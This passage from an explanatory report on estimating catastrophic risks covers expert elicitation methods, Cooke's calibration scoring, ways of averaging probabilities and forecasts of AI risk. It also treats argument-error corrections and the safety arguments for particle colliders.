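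Later risk models also indicate how wide the range should have been. David Lochbaum, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, compared risk estimates for plants of the same design. The owners of the twin plants Callaway and Wolf Creek reported figures that differed 10- to 20-fold for some events. Watts Bar was at first estimated to be about 13 times as likely as its sister plant Sequoyah to have an accident, but only twice as likely after a recalculation. Differences that large between near-identical plants must come mostly from the analysts' choices, and a factor of 5 would not cover them.

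More data and better models have not removed such differences. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) compares how the NRC and the industry rated the same events. For the ten most serious events in an NRC study of 1969 to 1979, the industry's figures averaged about 12 per cent of the NRC's. For ten events since 2000, they averaged about 13 per cent. The second comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because its ten events came from the NRC's two most serious categories, which favours events with high NRC estimates. Even so, in the closest of the ten, the industry's figure was half the NRC's.

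## Obtaining and combining expert judgement

Some branches of the event tree will rest only on expert opinion. If nobody can test ten-year-old cabinets in time, for example, the laboratory's assessors will have to rely on engineers' judgement. Structured elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining, checking and combining such judgements. The main reason to use it, rather than just ask the best-known engineer in the field, is that experts tend to be overconfident. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies in which 530 experts had given ranges for quantities in their own fields. For about three-quarters of the experts, the ranges matched the true values so poorly that a standard statistical test would reject them.

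### From choosing experts to a final number

Reputation is a poor guide to who will estimate well. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues asked 76 people, mostly ecologists, to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and starfish density. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants were people no colleague had recommended.

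Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned people to eight groups, and by the end six of the group averages were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. The average of all 58 people who finished was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine. An assessor therefore needs perhaps ten people with different backgrounds, including a few spares, since a quarter of the reef panel dropped out. Everyone on the panel knew something about the subject, so the result does not support asking random members of the public.

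The question has to be one that measurement could in principle settle. Cooke and colleagues suggest describing an experiment that is possible but impractical. "How reliable are old cabinets?" becomes "If you spilled 100 millilitres of water in each of 1,000 ten-year-old cabinets of this model, how many would let any escape?" People misread even careful questions. Two of the 14 reef questions turned out to be ambiguous, although the agencies that collect the data had reviewed them. One participant predicted 60 starfish per two-minute survey, then saw the other answers, looked at the data again and changed the estimate to 0.6, when the true figure was 0.14. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend first testing the questions on one or two specialists. Anyone who helps to write the test questions can't be on the panel.

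All the experts should start from the same evidence file, which the earlier search provides. Hemming and colleagues gave background data only where a question was unclear without it, because people tend to anchor on any number they are shown. For a catastrophic risk, the greater danger seems to be that without a shared file, each expert may know a different part of a scattered literature.

The experts then answer privately. In the format used on the reef, each person gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The organisers rescale the ranges to the same confidence level to compare them. Suppose an engineer's best estimate is 20 leaking cabinets in 1,000, with a range of 10 to 40 and 60 per cent confidence. To convert this to an 80 per cent range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best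 estimate to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of about 7 to 47. The engineer sees the new range and can object to it.

Next, a facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names and asks people at the high and low ends to explain their reasoning, so that the group can share evidence and clear up misunderstandings. The experts then revise their estimates in private and do not have to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept scores anonymous and did not seek consensus, to prevent peer pressure from distorting individual judgements.

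The last step is to combine the experts' answers. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* distinguishes behavioural aggregation, in which the group agrees on an answer, from mathematical aggregation, in which a formula combines the individual answers. A formula is easier to inspect, and it prevents experts from getting their way by refusing to compromise.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

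The Delphi method is the oldest of the three main procedures. Experts answer questionnaires anonymously in several rounds, and between rounds the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and the experts' reasons for them. Many Delphi studies aim for consensus.

The reef study used IDEA ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a version of Delphi in which experts have a facilitated discussion, usually revise their estimates once, and aren't pushed to agree.

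Cooke's classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft in the Netherlands, weights experts' judgements by how well they do on test questions. The experts answer these alongside the questions the assessment is about, and the organisers already know the true answers to the test questions or soon will.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact between experts | Written summaries between rounds | Facilitated discussion | Optional |
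| Revision | Several rounds | Usually one | Not required |
| Usual way of combining answers | Mean or median of the last round | Equal-weight average | Average weighted by test results |
| Check on the experts' skill | None built in | Optional | Built in |

The evidence that discussion and revision improve estimates is encouraging but limited. Of the 44 people in the reef study who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80 per cent ranges contained the truth 69 per cent of the time before the discussion and 77 per cent afterwards, but only 13 questions could be scored, so that gain amounts to one more correct range. The study also had no control group, so people might have improved just by thinking again. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that groups using IDEA have accurately predicted which research findings other scientists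 would be able to replicate. As in the reef study, the answers to these questions were only a few months or years away.

### Scoring ten test questions

In Cooke's model, experts usually give three values for each quantity, which they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of being below, respectively. These values create four intervals, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time.

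Suppose an expert answers ten test questions and the true values fall 3, 2, 2, 3 across the four intervals. Six of the ten are outside the expert's 90 per cent ranges, when a well-calibrated expert would expect one. The calibration score takes three steps:

1. Compare the observed shares, *s* = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), with the expected ones, *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), by adding up *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the intervals. This gives 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.751.
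2. Multiply by twice the number of questions: 20 × 0.751 = 15.0.
3. Find the chance that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this large through bad luck. If the questions are independent, the result roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and the chance is about 0.002.

That chance is the score, so higher is better.

| True values in each interval | Calibration score |
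| --- | --- |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

The first row is the best possible result with ten questions, because the number of answers in each interval must be a whole number. An expert could get the second row by giving absurdly wide ranges, so Cooke's model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, but experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

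The third row comes from an example by Hanea and Nane. Two experts gave identical answers, except that four of one expert's middle values were exactly right. An exact match counts as falling in the lower interval, so this expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, even though the lower-scoring expert's guesses were better. Hanea and Nane regard both experts as well calibrated and warn against reading much into such differences. But if their information scores were equal, the higher-scoring expert would get about twice the weight of the other.

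Cooke originally advised using eight to ten calibration questions, but critics have long thought ten too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions for a workshop that lasts at least a day and has no more than 35 real questions.

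A newer criticism is that test questions are often related. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) describes a political violence study in which eight of the 21 test questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide surge would have put most of those answers above the experts' median estimates, so a well-calibrated expert would have failed the test because of one surprise. Calleo estimates that in three such studies, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the figure depends a good deal on how one models the relationship between questions.

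The effect on scores can be large. If the ten questions above were worth only five independent ones, the result in step 2 would halve and the score for 3, 2, 2, 3 would rise from 0.002 to about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Calleo rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies. By the standard method, 75 per cent scored below 0.05. Counting each study's questions as half their number reduced this to 53 per cent. So the finding that most experts are overconfident probably still holds, but in a weaker form.

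### Whether the weights improve forecasts

The early evidence for Cooke's performance weights came from scoring the combined forecasts on the same questions used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this favours Cooke's model and doesn't show whether the weights work on other questions. The objection is fair, since performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies on the questions used to set them, but in only 26 on questions held back for testing (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*).

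Cooke and colleagues later extended the second test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42 of them. They set the weights using about 80 per cent of the test questions and scored the forecasts on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. For example, holding back two of ten questions gives 45 possible splits.

Others had found a smaller advantage for performance weights. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, held back one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but later found none across 40. Cooke replies that holding back single questions is biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that question. The bias is real, but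 some of it must remain when two questions out of ten are held back.

Performance weights won in these tests because their ranges were narrower, and the tests multiply a score for narrowness by a score for calibration. Equal weights had the better average calibration score on the held-back questions, 0.54 against 0.43. Both scores are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. But for a catastrophic risk, a range that is too narrow usually does more harm than one that is too wide, so the number of wins overstates the advantage of performance weights.

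Colson and Cooke cite one result that does not depend on Cooke's own scores. In tests on older studies, the median of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the true value than the equal-weighted median 74 per cent of the time. The 75 million comparisons behind this figure reuse a much smaller set of questions, so it is less precise than the number of comparisons suggests.

Cooke and colleagues found better evidence that experts differ in skill by randomly reassigning each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration was higher than in 95 per cent of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. There are therefore real differences in skill for a test to measure, even if ten questions measure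 them crudely.

### Averaging one in ten with one in a million

Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The ordinary, arithmetic average is

(0.1 + 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 + 0.000001) / 5 ≈ 0.02,

or 2 per cent. The geometric average multiplies the five numbers and takes the fifth root, which is the same as averaging the powers of ten:

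10^(−(1 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/5) = 10^(−3.8) ≈ 0.00016,

or 0.016 per cent. The same five opinions give answers that differ by a factor of almost 130.

The arithmetic average is easiest to justify when the experts hold rival theories. If one of the five is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent. This figure is needed to calculate the expected number of deaths, and a single confident sceptic cannot cancel another expert's warning. If the most sceptical expert said one in a billion instead of one in a million, the arithmetic average would hardly change, but the geometric average would fall to about a quarter of its value, and it would fall to zero if any expert said zero.

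The case for the geometric average is that a single expert accounts for 99 per cent of the arithmetic average. Four of the five experts think the risk is at most 1 in 1,000, which a reader could not tell from the figure of 2 per cent. If the experts are all estimating the same thing from similar evidence and tend to be wrong by multiples, as people are with very small numbers, then the geometric average, which averages the powers of ten, is a sensible summary. Colson and Cooke mention another argument from the literature, that geometric averaging is "externally Bayesian", meaning that the result is the same whether the experts update on new evidence before or after their views are combined. This property requires rescaling the probabilities of all outcomes so that they add up to one. Without rescaling, they can fail to do so. For example, if two experts say 1 per cent and 99 per cent, the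 geometric average is about 10 per cent for the event and also about 10 per cent for its not happening.

For unprecedented catastrophes, the arithmetic average is easier to justify, because experts who differ by a factor of 100,000 must disagree about how the world works, not just make small errors around a shared view. But the average then depends almost entirely on whether the first expert deserves a fifth of the weight. The assessors should therefore find out why that expert said 1 in 10 before averaging, and they should publish all five estimates.

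Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can also mislead. If one expert's 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts think unlikely. Cooke and colleagues call this a common and rather severe mistake. They recommend averaging the probabilities instead, which here would spread the forecast over both ranges. In 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, ranges averaged by their ends failed a calibration test. Hemming and colleagues also averaged the ends, but their groups' ranges were close to the right width, perhaps because discussion had already brought the experts' ranges closer together.

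### The forecasting tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which offered rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They included specialists in these subjects and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent, a gap that months of argument did little to close.

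By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI systems went on to achieve on three standard tests:

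| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general and professional knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The overall tie gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. The AI questions favour the experts, but less than the table suggests, because the three tests measure much the same progress and so should count as one surprise. Predicting correctly how fast AI will improve also doesn't guarantee a correct estimate of how dangerous it will be. The results are still a strong reason to doubt any low estimate of AI risk from 2022 that relied on slow progress.

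### The Delphi study of 272 AI experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method to compare the risks from AI. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Each expert had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 79 per cent of the experts completed all three. After each round, participants saw charts of the group's answers and the reasons for them, with names removed.

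The experts considered 24 kinds of risk but rated only those they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights. They rated each risk twice, once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards and once assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

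| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards (95% interval) | With practical safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive pressure | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With new safeguards, that number fell to five, but all 24 risks still had a chance above 5 per cent.

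These numbers are high partly because of how catastrophe is defined. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage, so an expert thinking mainly of money could give a high figure without expecting anything like a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They note that the forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures, from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for events that would kill some 800 million people. The highest figure in the table is about 60 times the tournaments' 0.35 per cent. Nobody can say how much of that difference comes from the definition and how much from the people asked.

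The experts probably worry more than most, because people who volunteer for a study of AI risk tend to be concerned about it, and each rated only their own specialities. They answered no test questions, so their calibration is unknown. The reported figures are arithmetic averages, so a minority with very high estimates has a large effect on them, and Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most sharply about how much probability to put on catastrophe. The intervals in the table indicate only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they would be narrow for a large panel that was unanimous and wrong.

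The experts were not asked how likely it is that at least one of the 24 risks will cause a catastrophe by 2030. Based on their separate estimates, the chance would be roughly 90 per cent if the risks were independent and about 22 per cent if they overlapped completely. The categories do overlap, since an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon belongs in two of them. The study is more useful for its ranking and the experts' reasons than for its absolute numbers. Even the ranking is uncertain at the top, where four of the five average severity ratings are within 0.02 of one another on a five-point scale.

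### Language models as simulated experts

Experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers are trying language models instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) uses the IDEA protocol to estimate the inputs of AI risk models. Because few people know both AI and the particular danger, it also explores using language models as estimators, after checking their results against those of human experts. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) pilots the use of language models to rate how well governments could respond to AI emergencies, as a step towards a large human panel. The pilot covered 13 of 65 government capabilities, and the paper places little weight on the results.

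A model can answer thousands of questions overnight, but repeated answers from one model are not a crowd. If the errors of *n* estimates all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as good as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.8, a thousand runs are worth 1.25 independent experts. Telling the model to answer as a virologist and then as an engineer may vary the wording more than the errors. Human panels suffer from this as well. Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth fewer than three independent ones, which is a reason to recruit people who were trained in different places and disagree.

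Testing a model's calibration is also harder than testing a person's. The model may have read the answers to any question about the past, so a fair test must use events that happened after its training data ends and block its access to the internet. Agreement with human experts is even weaker evidence, because the model has learned from experts' writing and may share their mistakes. When the subject is the danger of AI, assessors would also be consulting the kind of system they are assessing.

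For now, models are more useful for assisting a panel with tasks that don't require anyone to trust the models' probabilities. They can check questions for ambiguous wording before the experts see them, or suggest arguments the panel has overlooked. Saeri and colleagues used them to help summarise the experts' comments.

### Whether skill carries over to unprecedented events

Cooke's model tests experts on questions with known answers and assumes that those who do well will also do well on the real questions. The test questions cannot be about a catastrophe that has never happened, because their answers must be known. Hanea and Nane, who favour the model, see no reason to expect good test performance to carry over when the test and the real questions are different kinds of task. They cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to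 be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. This is a problem for catastrophic-risk assessment, which relies heavily on judging whether safeguards will fail together.

Cooke's tests on held-back questions do not answer the objection. Those questions come from the same field, in the same format, and have known answers, so success on them is evidence only of skill at answering similar questions. The shuffling test has the same limit.

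Assessors can ask experts about individual branches of the event tree instead of the catastrophe as a whole, and many of these questions closely resemble ones with known answers, which can be used to test the experts. When a parasite turned up in a species of oyster where nobody had studied it, one panel's test questions covered the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. The laboratory's assessors could likewise test engineers on leaks from old cabinets of other makes. This works less well for AI because, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, nobody can list the ways a system might fail as engineers can for a reactor.

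Failing the test is more informative than passing it. Someone whose 90 per cent ranges miss six times out of ten on familiar matters is unlikely to become more careful on unfamiliar ones. Passing is weaker evidence, especially for tiny probabilities, because ten questions can show whether an expert's 5 per cent estimates are roughly right, but checking one-in-a-million estimates would take millions of questions.

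Equal weights assume that everyone on the panel is equally good, and the shuffling test suggests that this is usually false. That justifies giving less weight to experts who do badly on relevant questions, but it hardly justifies giving nearly all the weight to the top scorer, as Cooke's model often does. Moderate weights seem justified where the test questions are close to the real ones. But nobody has a comparable question with a known answer for a branch such as the chance that one infected worker starts a pandemic, on which Klotz's two estimates differed almost fortyfold. For such a branch, it is safer to weight the experts equally and publish every estimate.

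## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

Assessors can find the evidence, choose good experts and combine the numbers correctly, and still get the wrong answer because of an argument error, which is a flaw in the theory, model or calculation behind the estimate. Such errors matter most when the estimated risk is tiny. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance that the report contains a serious mistake is almost certainly higher, but the reported figure leaves it out. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how a reader can account for it.

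### Correcting a reported risk

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The report gives P(*X*|*A*), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, but the reader wants P(*X*), its probability whether or not the argument is sound.

1. The argument is either sound or unsound, so P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*).
2. By the multiplication rule used for the event tree, P(*X* and *A*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*), and likewise for "not *A*".
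3. Putting these together gives

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a more impressive first term would hardly change the answer.

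| Reported chance of catastrophe | Corrected chance, with the same two assumptions |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in a million |

Ord and colleagues use data on retractions to support the figure of 1 in 1,000 for flawed arguments. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model gave an estimated rate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. These rates are only a rough guide to the chance that a physics report is wrong. They may be too high for a well-known safety case, which experts examine more closely than most medical papers, or too low because some serious errors never lead to a retraction.

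### Errors of theory, model and calculation

An argument can go wrong in three places. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers use a theory of gravity. They build a model from it by choosing which bodies to include and measuring their positions, speeds and masses. Then they calculate the asteroid's path. The argument is sound only if the theory (*T*) and the model (*M*) are adequate for the purpose and the calculation (*C*) is correct:

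P(*A*) = P(*T*) × P(*M*|*T*) × P(*C*).

The formula treats calculation errors as unrelated to the other two kinds. This seems reasonable because people make arithmetic mistakes in both good and bad models.

Calculation errors are common even when lives are at stake. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies in which 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involved a wrong dose. They assume that risk assessors are more careful and suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. A search routine in the standard Java software library contained a bug for nine years before anyone noticed, because it failed only on very large lists. Ordinary software used to study extreme events could likewise fail on inputs that rarely come up in other uses.

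Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a theory error. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. It is actually about 4.5 billion years old. His calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. A geologist who forgot radioactivity today would make a model error, because the theory now includes it.

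### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954, as an example of a model error. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and thought it could be anywhere from 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

Ord and colleagues write that the designers had neglected the "decay" of lithium-7, which then supplied most of the energy. This description is loose, because lithium-7 is stable and does not decay. When a fast neutron hits its nucleus, it breaks up into tritium (a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily), a helium nucleus and a slower neutron, which can make more tritium from lithium-6. About 10 of the 15 megatons came from fission in the uranium around the fuel, so lithium-7 did not directly supply most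 of the energy. The extra tritium could still have mattered, because fusion produces the fast neutrons that drive this fission.

The usual explanation for the unexpectedly large yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo test, that the designers underestimated the contribution of lithium-7, now appears to be false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, confirm that lithium-7 was poorly understood at the time. Los Alamos's estimate of how readily fast neutrons produce tritium from it rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when physicists there recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield. Colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme conditions, but they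 think the reason may never be known.

Castle Bravo is still a good example of experts being badly wrong about something important, and the error was probably in the model. It also shows how hard it can be to learn from past failures. Physicists and historians repeated a plausible explanation for decades, and correcting only the lithium-7 data would have left the real fault in place.

### Cosmic rays and colliders

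Particle colliders are the best-studied example of argument error because the case for their safety rests almost entirely on argument. They smash particles together at close to the speed of light, and critics have worried that a new collider might create something that destroys the Earth.

Physicists usually answer that similar collisions have long happened in nature without causing a disaster. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and one another for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument against the possibility of vacuum decay. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and if so, a violent enough collision might start a bubble of a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Hut and Rees estimated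 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions had occurred in the part of the universe from which such a bubble could have reached us.

The argument drew public attention in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in *Scientific American* that people might worry about "strangelets", but that a disaster was "not plausible". According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), his comment set off a surge of questions from the press. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety review.

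The matter around us contains two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contained a third kind, the strange quark. If a stable, negatively charged strangelet came to rest, it would attract and absorb atomic nuclei and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would repel nuclei.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found good theoretical reasons to doubt each step. Strange matter is probably unstable in small lumps and probably has a positive charge, and making a strangelet in such a hot collision would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. The review used one model of how particles clump together to estimate the chance of producing a typical dangerous strangelet over RHIC's lifetime at about 2 in 10³⁵. It also cited the Moon's survival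 of about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei from space and iron in its surface, though most were at lower energies than RHIC's.

### The strangelet bound

The Moon argument is incomplete, because the Moon might have survived even if RHIC's strangelets were deadly. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to come to rest intact. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, any strangelet it produces keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up in the next collision.

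Three physicists at the European laboratory CERN found a way round this, in Dar, De Rújula and Heinz's *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). Occasionally two cosmic rays meet head-on in space, as the beams do in a collider. A slow strangelet made there would drift with the surrounding gas until the gas formed a star, which it would then destroy in an explosion like a supernova. If *p* is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet, the bound follows in four steps:

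1. A star like the Sun would have collected about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets from the gas that formed it.
2. A galaxy with 25 billion stars, each lasting about 10 billion years, would lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars to strangelets each year.
3. Galaxies have at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed half as many again. So strangelets destroy fewer than 0.0025 stars per year, and *p* is below 10⁻¹⁹.
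4. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

Ord and colleagues state this bound as 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, while Jaffe and colleagues state it as 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the collider's planned ten years. The two figures are equivalent, and both come from the original limit of 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. If strangelets consumed stars very slowly, the bound would be a hundred times weaker.

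Jaffe and colleagues then pointed out a gap in this argument too. If a strangelet lived for longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, it would decay harmlessly in space, yet it could last long enough at RHIC to come to rest and start growing. They considered such a particle highly contrived. But they conceded that on worst-case assumptions there was no "totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit", and they based their conclusion mainly on theory.

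The method also gives weaker results for more powerful machines, because cosmic rays with the necessary energy are rarer. For lead collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), Dar and colleagues found a safety margin about 50,000 times smaller and advised looking for better arguments. By the same arithmetic, the upper bound on the risk rises to about 1 in 10,000 per year.

### Kent's 120 deaths

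The physicist Adrian Kent objected to how both groups had described their bounds. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied the ten-year bound of 2 in 100 million by the world's population of 6 billion, which gives 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so Kent thought the bound alone could not show that the collider was safe. Alvaro De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd".

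The figure of 120 is an upper limit on the expected death toll, not a forecast, and the true risk may be zero, as Kent says. But that upper limit is the right test of whether the bound is reassuring by itself. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk equalled their bound, running it for that long would have about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth.

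The Brookhaven reviewers had made a similar mistake. In the first version of their review, they wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000, derived from the Moon's survival, left "a comfortable margin of error". They dropped the phrase after Kent criticised it, and a better calculation made the bound ten times tighter. Kent later suggested a reason for the confusion. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made some 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and it would almost certainly not have survived. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, they would have made about one, and the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster, but almost no evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance of one.

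Kent also asked how low the bound should be. The target in British rules for nuclear waste was to keep the risk of killing a handful of people below one in a million per year. Applied consistently to a disaster that would kill everyone, that standard requires a risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and lower still if future generations count. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the risk with that of a giant asteroid impact, which is roughly 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one.

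No single argument of ordinary reliability could meet Kent's standard. If an argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 1 in a trillion.

### Evidence that only survivors can see

An observer selection effect also weakens Hut and Rees's argument. Nobody could be alive to observe vacuum decay on Earth, as with past human extinctions, so people would find themselves on a surviving planet however rare such planets were. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, conclude that the Earth's long survival gives a false sense of security.

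The effect is much weaker for strangelets and black holes. If either had consumed Mars or a distant star, people on Earth would probably have survived to notice. A bubble of vacuum decay, however, would expand at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it reached them.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, most regions of space would not have lasted that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than about once per billion years in any one place. The Brookhaven review had claimed that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least a thousand times as often as a collider would. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this claim with their own limit to put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹²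 per year.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that the Earth's formation date is no evidence about dangers that can destroy a planet only after it has formed, since an early planet and a late one have the same chance of surviving such dangers for the next few billion years. This is correct for asteroids, strangelets and black holes. It does not seem to affect vacuum decay, the danger for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument, because vacuum decay would destroy a region of space whether or not it contained a planet yet. Kent also pointed out that, on conservative assumptions, the Brookhaven review supports a factor of ten rather than a thousand. This second criticism weakens the case for the figure of 10⁻¹² more than the first does.

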